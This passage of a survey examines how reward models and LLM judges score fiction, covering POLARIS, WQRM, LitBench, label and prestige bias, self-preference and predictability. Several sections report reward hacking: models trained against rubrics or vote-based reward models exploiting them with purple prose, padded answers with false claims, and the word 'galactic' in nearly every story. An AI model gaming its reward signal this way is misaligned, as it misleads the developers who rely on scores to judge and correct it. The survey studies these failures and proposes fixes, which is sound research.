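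Zhang and colleagues also tried training an ordinary reward model on excellent answers. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write pairs of answers and GPT-4.1 choose the better one in each pair. Training with this reward model produced a win rate of 22.4%, compared with 26.8% when the pairs came from the model they wanted to improve. Combining both kinds of pairs raised the win rate to 30.7%, but the HealthBench score barely changed, at 0.303 compared with 0.304 without Gemini's answers. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned superficial features of the excellent answers that appeal to an LLM judge.

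None of this tested fiction. When Zhang and colleagues chose general prompts by hand, they left out creative writing and anything else without an objectively better answer. They gave "Tell me a good bedtime story" as an example of an unsuitable request.

### A published story in every group

Rajendhran and colleagues addressed the bedtime-story problem with POLARIS. They bought 100 short-story anthologies and selected 1,388 stories of up to 4,000 words by 431 authors. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a prompt for each story. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that anyone can download. Training took two days and cost just under $500.

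Many of these exemplars aren't famous, but they are all published stories, so they still reflect editors' tastes. According to the anthologies' labels, 28% of the stories are literary realism, only 3% are crime or mystery, and 43% have a serious literary tone.

The judge, also Gemini 3 Flash, awards up to 100 points across six positive dimensions:

- fulfillment of the prompt
- narrative arc and pacing
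- depth and agency of the characters
- voice and distinctive style
- vividness of the scenes
- thematic and emotional richness

It subtracts up to 151 points for ten kinds of fault: violations of the prompt, incoherence, generic language, too much summary, too much explanation, structural drift, weak dialogue, mechanical errors, predictability and overwrought language. It can also add or subtract up to 8 points for anything the list doesn't cover.

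Most of the dimensions reflect narrative theory and research on how people assess stories. The dimensions for generic language and predictability came from comparing stories by language models with stories by people. That comparison shows what is wrong with machine-written fiction, but not what separates good human stories from ordinary ones.

Each training group contains five attempts by the model and the published story for the same prompt. The judge scores all six by the same rules. The next step is to calculate each story's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the story's probability. For the published story,

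advantage = α × (r − m) / s,

where r is its reward, m is the average reward of the model's five attempts, and s is their standard deviation. The weight α rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 training steps. The model's attempts use the same formula without α.

Suppose the five attempts have an average reward of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10:

- A published story with a reward of 0.70 gets an advantage of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.
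- A model's attempt with a reward of 0.60 gets an advantage of 1.
- A published story with a reward of 0.40 gets an advantage of 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4, so training makes it less likely.

The last case couldn't happen with preference pairs in which the exemplar always wins. Here the judge can overrule the anthology's editors.

When the published story scores higher, though, training raises the probability of its exact words, including any accidental features. Training also led to some memorization. Rajendhran and colleagues gave the model the opening of a training story and the reasoning text it had seen in training. In about 17% of 400 tests, the model reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) of the original, and in 6% to 7% it reproduced all 2,048 tokens they checked. When given only the prompt, it never reproduced 50 consecutive tokens in 500 tests.

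### What the published stories added

To find out whether the published stories helped, Rajendhran and colleagues trained another copy of the model with six attempts of its own in each group. They also fine-tuned a third copy on the published stories without any rubric. GPT-5.4 scored the results on the POLARIS rubric and on EQ-Bench Longform, a separate rubric with some of the same concerns:

| Version of the model | POLARIS rubric, all lengths | POLARIS rubric, 8,000–12,000 words | EQ-Bench Longform, all lengths |
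|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.5 | −11.8 | 42.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the stories | −60.6 | −71.2 | 26.0 |
| Trained with the rubric only | 49.7 | 37.7 | 58.2 |
| Trained with the rubric and the stories | 52.1 | 44.1 | 59.8 |

The rubric alone produced 93% of the total improvement on the POLARIS rubric. Adding the published stories made more difference for very long stories, even though no training story was longer than 4,000 words. The researchers trained each version only once, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. On LongBench-Write, another test, the version without the stories scored slightly higher, 82.1 against 81.2.

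Fine-tuning on the published stories made the model's writing bad and far too long. The copies of GPT-4o that imitated single authors so well started from a larger model and didn't have to invent a whole story. Training on good prose evidently isn't enough to make a model write well.

Two people rated 60 texts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred POLARIS to the original model in 67.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win (95% confidence interval 55% to 80%). It won 51.2% against a model three times as large. The raters agreed only moderately (weighted kappa 0.36). They did not read anything by the version trained without published stories, so the evidence that the stories helped comes only from LLM judges.

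### Published stories against leading models

The judges didn't automatically favor published fiction. On the POLARIS rubric, GPT-5.4 gave its own stories an average of 72.4 and the published ones 68.7. Claude Opus 4.6 received 61.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 57.5. GPT-5.4 may have favored its own style, but Gemini 3 Flash also ranked GPT-5.4 first when it compared stories in pairs:

| Writer | Elo rating |
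|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1574 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1468 |
| Published human stories | 1464 |
| POLARIS | 1419 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1387 |

Elo ratings use the Bradley–Terry rule on a different scale. On the usual Elo scale, a 110-point lead means GPT-5.4's story would beat the published one about 65% of the time. Length mattered, however. Published stories of 8,000 to 12,000 words averaged 71.4 on the POLARIS rubric, while GPT-5.4's stories of that length averaged 59.5.

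A judge that simply rewarded resemblance to published fiction would have ranked the published stories first at every length, so the rankings are evidence against this crude version of the resemblance claim. They don't show that GPT-5.4 writes better short stories than professional authors, because no human readers compared the two.

Training moves the model toward a published story only if the judge scores the story higher than the model's attempts. The rankings suggest that if developers trained GPT-5.4 this way with short stories, the published story would often have a negative advantage, and training would push the model away from it.

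### Purple prose and the limits of penalties

Rajendhran and colleagues added overwrought language to the list of faults late, after they saw that models trained toward the positive dimensions consistently wrote purple prose. As in the derivation for exemplar rewards, training probably exaggerated features that raised the score, such as vivid scenes and a distinctive voice.

The penalty doesn't seem to have fixed the problem. Human readers praised the final model's voice and atmosphere but often found its language heavy or full of jargon, and one thought many of its puns felt "too 'try hard'". They also noticed contradictory details. The researchers didn't test the penalty separately, so the prose might have been worse without it.

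Penalties can also create loopholes. A very short story has few sentences for a judge to fault, so it can get an inflated score. POLARIS therefore multiplies the reward by the square root of the ratio of the story's length to the requested length. A story a quarter as long as requested keeps half its reward.

### What a rubric leaves out

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examines rubrics with far fewer penalties. Its researchers trained a model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong judge, and checked the results with three leading models. Every 25 training steps, they counted how often the judge had begun to credit a criterion but all three checking models rejected that credit.

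With the weak judge, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The weak judge often accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or merely mentioned the right topic.

A better judge couldn't fix the flaws in the rubric. In the medical experiment with the strong judge, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On 7-point scales, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

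The balance of the criteria may explain this. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 9% went to criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or check that a fault was absent. During training, the answers went from meeting 27.6% of the presence criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share of verification and absence criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also became longer and included more claims, both true and false.

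The researchers say this evidence is correlational. To show that the imbalance caused the decline, they would have to train models on the same criteria with different weights. The verdicts without a rubric also came from language models, not doctors.

Still, there is good reason to expect the same imbalance wherever people draw criteria from exemplars. The rubrics in this study came from a collection generated from reference answers. A reference answer shows facts but not the mistakes its author avoided. Similarly, an editor who reads fifty prize-winning stories sees very little bad dialogue and may not think to penalize it. Rajendhran and colleagues had plenty of bad stories to read, which probably helped them write penalties.

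### Learning from an editor's changes

Expert editing can also reveal faults. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,282 paragraphs written by language models and then edited by professional writers. They assumed that each edited paragraph was better than its draft, and they also had quality scores from 1 to 10 for both. They trained a reward model called WQRM on 1,000 of these pairs.

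Each draft and its revision have the same subject and mostly the same sentences, which makes them a closely matched pair for comparison. WQRM also responds to small improvements. When the researchers applied an expert's edits to a draft one at a time, each edit raised the median score by 0.2.

In a blind test, nine professional writers ranked three versions of 100 texts: a model's first draft, a randomly chosen revision by a model, and the highest-scoring of 20 revisions according to WQRM. The versions' average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, respectively, where 1 is best. Overall, WQRM agreed with the experts in 66% of comparisons. An individual expert preferred the higher-scoring version 55% of the time when the scores differed by less than half a point, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

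On a benchmark of five existing datasets, WQRM agreed with human preferences 74.3% of the time on average, compared with 64.3% for OpenAI's o3, the best model without special training. But the tasks differ widely, and one of the five datasets consists entirely of pairs of human and AI texts. WQRM scored 99.8% on it, and the AI detector Pangram scored 100%. Without that dataset, WQRM's average falls to 67.9% and o3's to 63.5%. WQRM's lead therefore comes partly from recognizing AI prose, as one would expect from a model that learned from corrections to AI drafts.

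### Giving famous authors a score of ten

Chakrabarty and colleagues also wanted to compare language models with the best human writers, but they had trained WQRM only on AI drafts and their revisions. They therefore added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 paragraphs that MFA students had published in prestigious magazines, each scored 7.5. They based these scores on the writers' standing and the place of publication, so the training of this version assumed that prestige indicates quality.

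The retrained model gave passages by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, compared with 4.8 to 6.6 for passages by language models working from short prompts. Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as evidence that WQRM generalizes, because it had seen only five of the authors in the test. But it could have merely learned to give human prose high scores.

One result hints at a preference for resemblance. MFA students' imitations of the award-winning authors received a median score of 8.6, well above the 7.5 that the researchers had assigned to students' published work. A scorer that rewarded stylistic fidelity would produce this pattern, but so would one that overrated all human writing. The imitators also had detailed summaries of the authors' passages to work from, which could also have raised their scores. Scoring the same students' original stories along with their imitations would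 help separate these explanations.

### Learning from Reddit votes

*LitBench* uses readers' votes instead of experts' edits. Its stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a forum on Reddit where people respond to one another's ideas for stories. The researchers paired stories that answered the same prompt and marked the one with more votes as the winner. They filtered the pairs to remove influences that have nothing to do with quality:

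- Each story had at least 10 votes, and the difference between the two was at least 25%.
- The winner was the later post, so it hadn't collected extra votes by being online longer.
- Winners were longer than losers as often as they were shorter. Before this step, 65% of the winners were longer.

The final training set had 43,827 pairs. Small reward models trained on much larger but less carefully filtered sets leveled off at 65% and 70% accuracy, and one of them strongly preferred longer stories. Matching the pairs evidently helped more than adding data, but it can control only for influences that researchers already suspect. *LitBench* acknowledges that humor, social dynamics and an author's reputation may also affect votes.

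Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge not trained on these pairs, agreed with the votes 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the best reward models. Asking a trained judge to explain its reasoning first reduced its accuracy to 72%. The researchers read 50 of the pairs and noticed that winners often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay. A statistical analysis also linked winning to characters' inner thoughts and warm family relationships, and losing to long explanations of an invented world. The winning features suit readers who are scrolling through stories that average 550 words, and a novel may need different ones.

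*LitBench*'s 78% and WQRM's 74.3% measure agreement with different labels, so they don't show which is the better judge. The best reward model from *LitBench* did take the same five tests as WQRM:

| Pairs in the test | Expert edits (WQRM) | Reddit votes (*LitBench*) |
|---|---|---|
| Human and AI texts | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Long texts, AI or human | 80.6% | 47.2% |
| AI drafts and expert revisions | 72.6% | 47.8% |
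| Award-winning authors and students' imitations | 67.3% | 66.8% |
| AI answers judged by the public | 51.0% | 53.8% |

The model trained on Reddit votes couldn't tell an AI draft from an expert's revision, presumably because its training pairs contained only human stories. But it matched WQRM on the one test in which people wrote both texts. Experts' edits and readers' votes may therefore share something that helps models judge human prose.

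### Training a model to win votes

The *LitBench* researchers hoped that their reward models would guide future story-writing systems. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried this with one of the released reward models in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. The reward model's score for the new stories kept rising, but the score on a separate EQ-Bench test of creative writing peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The story-writing model's reasoning mentioned r/WritingPrompts in 59% of cases, up from 1% at the start.

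There had been a warning sign when crowd workers compared the AI stories that a *LitBench* reward model ranked best and worst out of 64 for each prompt. They chose the higher-ranked story only 56.4% of the time. Readers disagree too much for any scorer to have reached 100%, but such a weak preference between the two extremes suggests that the ranking was poor. The model's success with existing works was a bad guide to its success with new ones, as with Sibley's man without taste.

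### Repairs during training

Baldo and colleagues propose adding new penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model examines 32 of the latest texts for habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and may add one penalty to a list. A judge then checks every new text against the list. This raised the peak EQ-Bench score to 62.1 and the final score to 60.5. The reward model's own score ended up lower than in the earlier run without penalties, which suggests that much of the extra score in that run came from exploiting the reward model.

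The researchers add each penalty only after a bad habit has appeared, so the method can't prevent one. They tried correcting the reward model instead in only one case, a counseling system, and it didn't work. They added about 15,000 pairs that contrasted good replies with examples of the known tricks, but the model they were training then learned mostly different ones.

Other developers change when or how often each criterion counts. *Rubric Curriculum RL* adds one of its 13 criteria every 100 steps, with originality last so that novelty doesn't come at the expense of coherence. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores responses on a random selection of the criteria, which avoids the work of writing penalties. This should make any single criterion harder to exploit, but the method can't penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

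Small details of the scoring program can matter too. *Writer-R1* (2026), which trains models on rubrics for open-ended writing, gives a text a reward of 0.4 whenever scoring fails. A text that deserved 0.3 would therefore get a higher reward if it caused scoring to fail.

Developers can also filter criteria by testing them on pairs of texts where they already know which is better. This removes vague or useless criteria, but it depends on accurate labels. Suppose each pair has one famous and one obscure book from the first imaginary population, in which ornate prose affects fame but not quality, and the famous book is labeled as better. When only one book in a pair is ornate, it is the famous one about 80% of the time. For distinctive dialogue, the figure is 64%. The filter would keep both criteria and rate ornateness as the better one. If each pair instead had one good and one ordinary book,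 labeled by blind readers who could tell them apart, the ornate book would be the better one only half the time, and the book with distinctive dialogue 78% of the time.

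## Tests of whether LLM judges favor the famous, the labeled and the predictable

An LLM judge could favor famous writing even without a rubric or an exemplar. Its training text includes many classics, along with reviews and essays praising them, so it may have learned which works people admire without learning to recognize what makes them good. It could also favor text with an impressive label or text it can easily predict. These biases are hard to tell apart because a famous passage may come with a famous name and also be predictable to a judge that has memorized it.

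### Passages the judge can name

Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, gave 30 short texts to DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The texts came in six tiers of five. The top tier held passages from novels by authors such as Toni Morrison and Virginia Woolf, and the lower tiers held literary journalism, news, blogs, social media and posts in the style of the anonymous forum 4chan. The model assigned each text to a tier and scored it out of 10.

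In its reasoning, the model named the source of 6 of the 30 texts, all in the top two tiers. It wrote of a George Orwell essay, "I recognize this as Orwell's work immediately." The four novels it named averaged 9.5, and the one it didn't name, James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, got 8. This comparison includes only one unnamed novel, and the model may have recognized that one without saying so.

Moëll wrote five new passages that imitated the five novelists but had different characters and settings. Over five runs, the originals averaged 9.3 and the pastiches 7.8. The gap could come from a bonus for recognized works or from the pastiches being worse than the originals, which Moëll admits they are.

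The pastiches are more informative about resemblance, which evidently didn't guarantee a high score. The imitation of Morrison averaged 9.0, but the imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro averaged only 5.8, and the model usually classed it with news reports. Ishiguro's narrators speak plainly, so an imitation may easily copy that plainness and little else.

### Damaging famous passages

Moëll also rewrote five famous passages to make them worse in particular ways. DeepSeek R1 scored every version five times, and QwQ, another reasoning model, scored them once:

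| Change to the passage | Points lost, DeepSeek R1 | Points lost, QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Imagery removed | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Rhythm flattened | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Voice made generic | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Sentence structure simplified | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| All of these | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The large losses for structure and voice suggest that both models were responding to the prose. A judge that scored only names would have kept giving high marks to any passage it could still identify.

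The rewriting may also have hidden where the passages came from, though. Morrison's *Beloved* begins "124 was spiteful. Full of a baby's venom." With simpler words, this became "124 was mean. Full of a baby's anger", which anyone who knows the novel would still recognize, and the passage lost only 0.5 points. With all the changes at once, it became "The house was bad. It had bad feelings", and it lost 6.4 points. Most readers would probably also mark that version down heavily, but some of the loss could come from the judge no longer identifying the passage as Morrison's. Asking the judge to name the source of every version would help show how much.

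DeepSeek R1's explanations often included praise for "precise vocabulary" in the best texts, but its scores barely changed when Moëll replaced the precise words with common ones. A rubric based on those explanations would probably give word choice much more weight than it had in the model's scoring. No human readers scored the same passages, so it is unclear whether the model gave word choice too little weight.

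### The same text under different labels

Labels are easier to study than recognition because researchers can change a label without changing the text. Haverals and Martin (2026) did this in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, using *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book by the French writer Raymond Queneau that tells one trivial story about a quarrel on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of his versions in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the story in the same 30 styles.

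In each comparison, 556 people and 13 language models chose the version that better matched the intended style. Some saw no labels. Others saw correct labels, which named Queneau and GPT-4, and a third group saw the labels swapped. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version:

| Evaluators | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
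| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Labeling GPT-4's text as Queneau's rather than GPT-4's raised its share by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 points among models. All 13 models were more sensitive to the labels than people were on average.

Queneau is a celebrated author, so this could have been a preference for fame. To check, Haverals and Martin tested the models with the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and also with "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI". Both pairs produced a bias of similar size, so the models were favoring human authorship and not Queneau's name. The researchers ran these follow-ups only with models, but fame probably matters little to the result for people too, because 69% of them said they didn't know the book, and leaving out those who did made no important difference.

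In a larger experiment, 14 models judged Queneau's versions against versions written by all 14 models, including their own. Calling the AI version human raised how often the judges chose it by 25.8 percentage points, so the bias isn't specific to GPT-4's writing.

Haverals and Martin suspect that models learn to defer to people when developers train them on human preferences. They didn't compare models before and after that training, so this remains a guess.

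### Reasons that change sides

One of the 30 styles was a lipogram, here a text without the letter *e*. Wright's translation follows the rule, while GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time under the correct label and 64% of the time when the label said a human had written it. One model's stated reason for choosing GPT-4's version was that it left out the letter throughout.

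People did the opposite, choosing the faulty lipogram 39% of the time when it was correctly labeled and 18% when it was falsely labeled as human-written. Only about 30 people saw each version of the labels, so the drop may be partly chance, but the human label didn't lead them to excuse the mistakes.

A precise criterion therefore doesn't protect a judge from labels if the judge never checks whether the text meets it. In the larger experiment, Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations, in which the same model discussed the same two texts under correct and swapped labels. When a model cited a formal rule in both explanations, it used the rule to support a different text after the swap in 30% of cases. When it cited clarity in both, this happened in only 9% of cases.

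Cockney dialect produced one of the largest swings. With correct labels, the models chose GPT-4's version 23% of the time and praised the phonetic spelling in Wright's translation. With the labels swapped, they chose GPT-4's version 90% of the time, and one model called Wright's translation "nearly incomprehensible".

The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so they may be rationalizations. The choices are stronger evidence that the labels had an effect, since the models switched to the other text in 32.5% of the pairs when only the labels changed.

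Haverals and Martin asked which text matched a style, so a label might matter less, or more, when a judge scores a story for quality. Many of the models are also old now, but the second experiment after this one used much newer models and also found a label effect.

### Harvard and Bridgewater State

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of scientific peer review, came closer to testing prestige. The study had GPT-4o-mini act as both editor and reviewer for recent papers from *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal. It attached invented authors to each paper and placed them at one of four universities. Harvard and Stanford represented high prestige, while Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus, represented low prestige.

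In the physical, biological and social sciences, the same papers received lower quality scores when they seemed to come from the less prestigious universities. The difference in the editor's scores remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

The effects on rejection were smaller, and most were not statistically significant after the correction. One exception was that, relative to men, the model as reviewer recommended rejection more often for women at low-prestige universities than for women at high-prestige ones. *PNAS* had already published all the papers, and the reviewer recommended rejecting only about 7% of submissions, so there wasn't much room for differences.

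This test covered only one small model and four universities, and a university's reputation isn't the same as a novel's. But the affiliation raised the score of an unchanged text, and the claim about fame depends on a source's reputation having that effect. A developer who tells a judge that one of two stories won a prize can't safely assume that the prize won't affect the scores.

### Labels on a judge's own work

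*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, for *self-preference*, a judge's bias toward its own work. Prose might reveal which model wrote it, so each model instead picked 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. The models then scored one another's selections on a 7-point scale.

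The average score was about 4.9 under the label "your own selection" and about 4.5 under "another language model". All ten judges gave higher scores under the first label, and the true source made almost no difference. The labels named no model, so a reputation for good writing can't explain the effect.

### Judges and low perplexity

If a judge favors its own writing without any labels, the cause must be in the text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges prefer text they find easy to predict, which usually includes their own answers. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question.

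GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference of the eight models tested. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

To test their explanation, Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and compared the judges' choices with people's in each group. Most judges favored the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did, and so did several Llama models that the researchers added later. It made little difference whether a judge had written one of the answers, except for two weak early models.

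The common claim that LLM judges favor low-perplexity text comes from this finding, which is a correlation. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't test whether perplexity explains self-preference in GPT-4, the model that showed the most of it, because they couldn't obtain its perplexities.

An answer can also be hard to predict because it is confused or wrong. Comparing the judges with people partly addresses this, but a judge might penalize mistakes that people overlook. And chat answers are a poor guide to fiction, where an unexpected sentence may be the best one.

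### A judge that gives almost everything a five

For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 human stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts and 100 stories by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored each story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without being told who had written it. A group of 115 people did the same for whichever stories they happened to see.

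| Quality | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories | People: human stories | People: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 4.90 | 5.00 | 3.16 | 3.27 |
| Originality | 4.68 | 5.00 | 3.13 | 3.18 |
| Novelty | 4.20 | 4.90 | 3.03 | 3.18 |
| Surprise | 4.77 | 4.90 | 3.20 | 3.07 |

The judge favored the AI stories on all 11 qualities. People clearly favored them on only two, authenticity and elaboration, and for people the differences in the table could all be due to chance. The judge's preference and the finding that models prefer text labeled as human-written can both be true, because a judge may favor the style of AI writing and still give a text a lower score when it is labeled as AI-written.

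Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but the term applies only loosely because Llama wrote none of the stories. Llama also gave every AI story a perfect score on six qualities, including creativity, so its scores could hardly show a preference among them. Such a judge would be nearly useless for training, because methods like GRPO depend on differences in score between a model's attempts.

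The judge generally gave lower scores to stories with higher perplexity. The relationship was moderate for originality and novelty, where one might expect the reverse. But people also gave slightly lower scores to less predictable stories, and among the AI stories alone, the judge's scores rose very slightly with perplexity. So the experiment shows that this judge favored AI stories more than people did, but not that predictability was the reason.

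The human ratings also have limitations. Each story received only about two, and individual ratings depend heavily on personal taste, so even an excellent judge would have correlated only modestly with the averages. Of the raters, 91% were native Italian speakers, and they could read the stories in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so some raters probably compared AI stories with AI translations of human ones.

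### Following writers and judges through training

Both experiments used finished models, so they can't show when a judge acquires its preferences. In post-training, developers optimize a model for preferences that may lean toward familiar text. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) asked in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* whether this training makes a model both write more predictably and reward predictable writing in others.

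The study used two small model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers published a copy of the model after each training stage. These stages include fine-tuning, followed by *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each copy wrote about 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

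The test measured predictability as the average surprise per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity. It used the raw model from the other family, with the prompt placed before the story. Post-training lowered this average by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2's stories and by 24% to 25% for Zephyr's. Zephyr's typical perplexity fell from about 8.2 to 4.9 after fine-tuning.

For the judges, Nik Khah and Bahreini estimated how each one's choices depended on predictability and length:

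chance of choosing story X over Y = a + b × (surprise of X − surprise of Y) + c × (difference in log length).

A negative b means the judge prefers the more predictable story. When the question was which story was better, OLMo-2's b was −0.057 before post-training and −0.069 after it. The two stories in an average pair differed in surprise by 0.40, so the preference for the predictable story grew from 0.057 × 0.40, or 2.3 percentage points, to 2.8 points. Zephyr's b rose from +0.024 to +0.076, a shift toward the less predictable story, but a different measure of surprise showed a tiny shift the other way.

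No trained judge's estimated preference for predictable stories grew by as much as one point. The test used only ten prompts, so the true change could be larger. After seeing the results, the researchers calculated a 95% upper bound of 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability. A preference that strong would be much smaller than the effect of a label, but it would still be a problem in training, where the optimizer can exploit a small preference thousands of times.

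These results don't refute Wataoka and colleagues, who asked whether judges prefer predictable text more strongly than people do. The results here concern whether post-training strengthens that preference. OLMo-2's raw model already slightly preferred predictable stories, so some judges may acquire the preference from their original training, which consists entirely of predicting text. This can't be true of every model, because Zephyr's raw model showed no such preference.

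Someone could also use the published copies to test the guess about deference to human authors. They would only need to give each copy the same pairs of texts twice, first with the correct labels and then with the labels swapped.

### When "more creative" means scrambled

Before measuring anyone's taste, Nik Khah and Bahreini checked that the judges could do the job at all. They showed each judge 60 pairs consisting of a story and the same story with its words in random order. The table shows how often the judge chose the intact story:

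| Judge | Asked which is better | Asked which is more creative |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, raw model | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2, after fine-tuning | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2, final | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr, raw model | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after fine-tuning | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr, final | 98% | 40% |

The fine-tuned Zephyr model rated the scrambled words more creative 87% of the time. The researchers think it treated "creative" as "unusual", in which case it rewards what Kant called original nonsense. The trained OLMo-2 models mostly answered "A", whichever story was in that position.

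These models are small, and a leading model might well pass. But many rubrics for fiction score originality or creativity, and a developer can run this check in minutes. Without it, the developer could easily miss the failure, because the same judges gave varied and sometimes sensible answers about creativity when both stories were intact.

Post-training also changed how the judges responded to length. When asked which story was better, Zephyr's judges came to favor longer stories more strongly, while OLMo-2's came to favor shorter ones. Correcting for length therefore takes more than subtracting a fixed bonus for long answers.

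### Why predictability is hard to isolate

In the main experiment, every pair contained stories from different stages of training. Stories from later stages were usually more predictable, but they may also have been better or worse in other ways. When the researchers adjusted for stage, some estimates changed sign. The researchers therefore report only that they found no evidence of the expected shift, and don't claim to know which way the judges lean.

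A cleaner test would use stories of equal quality from one model, differing only in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce such pairs with the final Zephyr model in three ways:

- They asked for a story that the model would have less than a 10% chance of writing. The results were no less predictable than usual.
- They raised the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often. This made the stories much less predictable, but some stopped making sense. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, hasn't existed for centuries.
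- They generated several ordinary stories for each prompt and paired more predictable ones with less predictable ones. In the four widest pairs, two of the less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic.

The researchers read eight of the pairs from the second and third methods without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. They never ran the judges on these pairs, because a judge that chose the more predictable story might have been choosing the better one.

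Two raters and eight pairs provide very little evidence about stories in general, and four of the pairs were deliberately extreme. The difficulty may also be specific to a small model that becomes incoherent when it writes something unusual. Human authors can evidently do better, since canonical novels are harder for GPT-2 to predict than most other novels. Researchers could have blind readers rate little-known published stories, then pair stories that have the same rating but different perplexities. If a judge chose the more predictable story in well over half the pairs, its preference would be hard to defend.

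### What hiding names can and cannot do

Removing labels is easy and eliminates the largest bias in these experiments. In Haverals and Martin's first experiment, the models split almost evenly between Queneau and GPT-4 when they saw no names. Chae and colleagues found that self-preference also disappeared without labels, after controlling for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. Their main analysis excluded two judges that each gave one of two neighboring scores at least 81% of the time. They also found no significant self-preference in a second analysis, which included all ten judges and allowed the bias to differ between them. The selections contained no prose, so the result doesn't rule out judges favoring their own style of writing.

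Removing an author's name doesn't hide it from a judge that can recognize the work. When Howell and colleagues removed the names from papers, GPT-4o-mini still correctly identified who wrote 6 out of 10, apparently from earlier versions and news coverage in its training text. The researchers had to change the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer do this. Rewording is acceptable for a scientific paper because the findings stay the same, but rewording a novel changes what the judge is supposed to assess, as Moëll's damaged passages show.

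A developer can ask the judge to name the source of each text and set aside any it identifies correctly. This will catch the obvious cases, but Cutting's students preferred familiar paintings that they didn't recognize, and something similar could happen in a model. A judge that has partly memorized a passage will probably predict it more easily, even if it can't name the source. Familiarity and predictability would then affect the score in the same direction.

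The safer method is to use texts that the judge can't have seen, such as unpublished stories by accomplished writers. The judge couldn't recognize these, but it could still favor those that resemble famous work. If it favors Morrison's style, for example, it will score a new story in that style higher with or without a label. Moëll's pastiches come closest to testing this, but nobody compared them with equally good stories in less familiar styles.

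LLM judges can also perform poorly when they have no such cues. In Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (2026), the best model agreed with experienced researchers on only 60% of 92 pairs of AI-written research proposals, while other researchers agreed with them on an estimated 77%.

Recognition could matter most in systems like POLARIS, where a judge scores a published story alongside the model's own attempts. If the judge remembers the story and scores it higher for that reason, the story's advantage rises, and training makes the model more likely to produce its exact words. A simple test would be to ask the judge to name the author of each anthology story, then check whether it scores the stories it can identify higher than blind readers do.

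## Where model training narrows what is written

In some of the models that researchers have tracked most closely, most of the sameness in writing appears while the model is only learning to copy example answers, before the stages that optimize for preferences or rewards. This suggests that learned preferences are not the main reason those models write alike.

### Elias and the lighthouse

Models' default stories can be very similar. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI five versions of the request "Write a story", and collected 1,000 stories per version from each model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name Elias in 26.5%. Elias was about 900 times as frequent in these stories as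 in a collection of contemporary novels.

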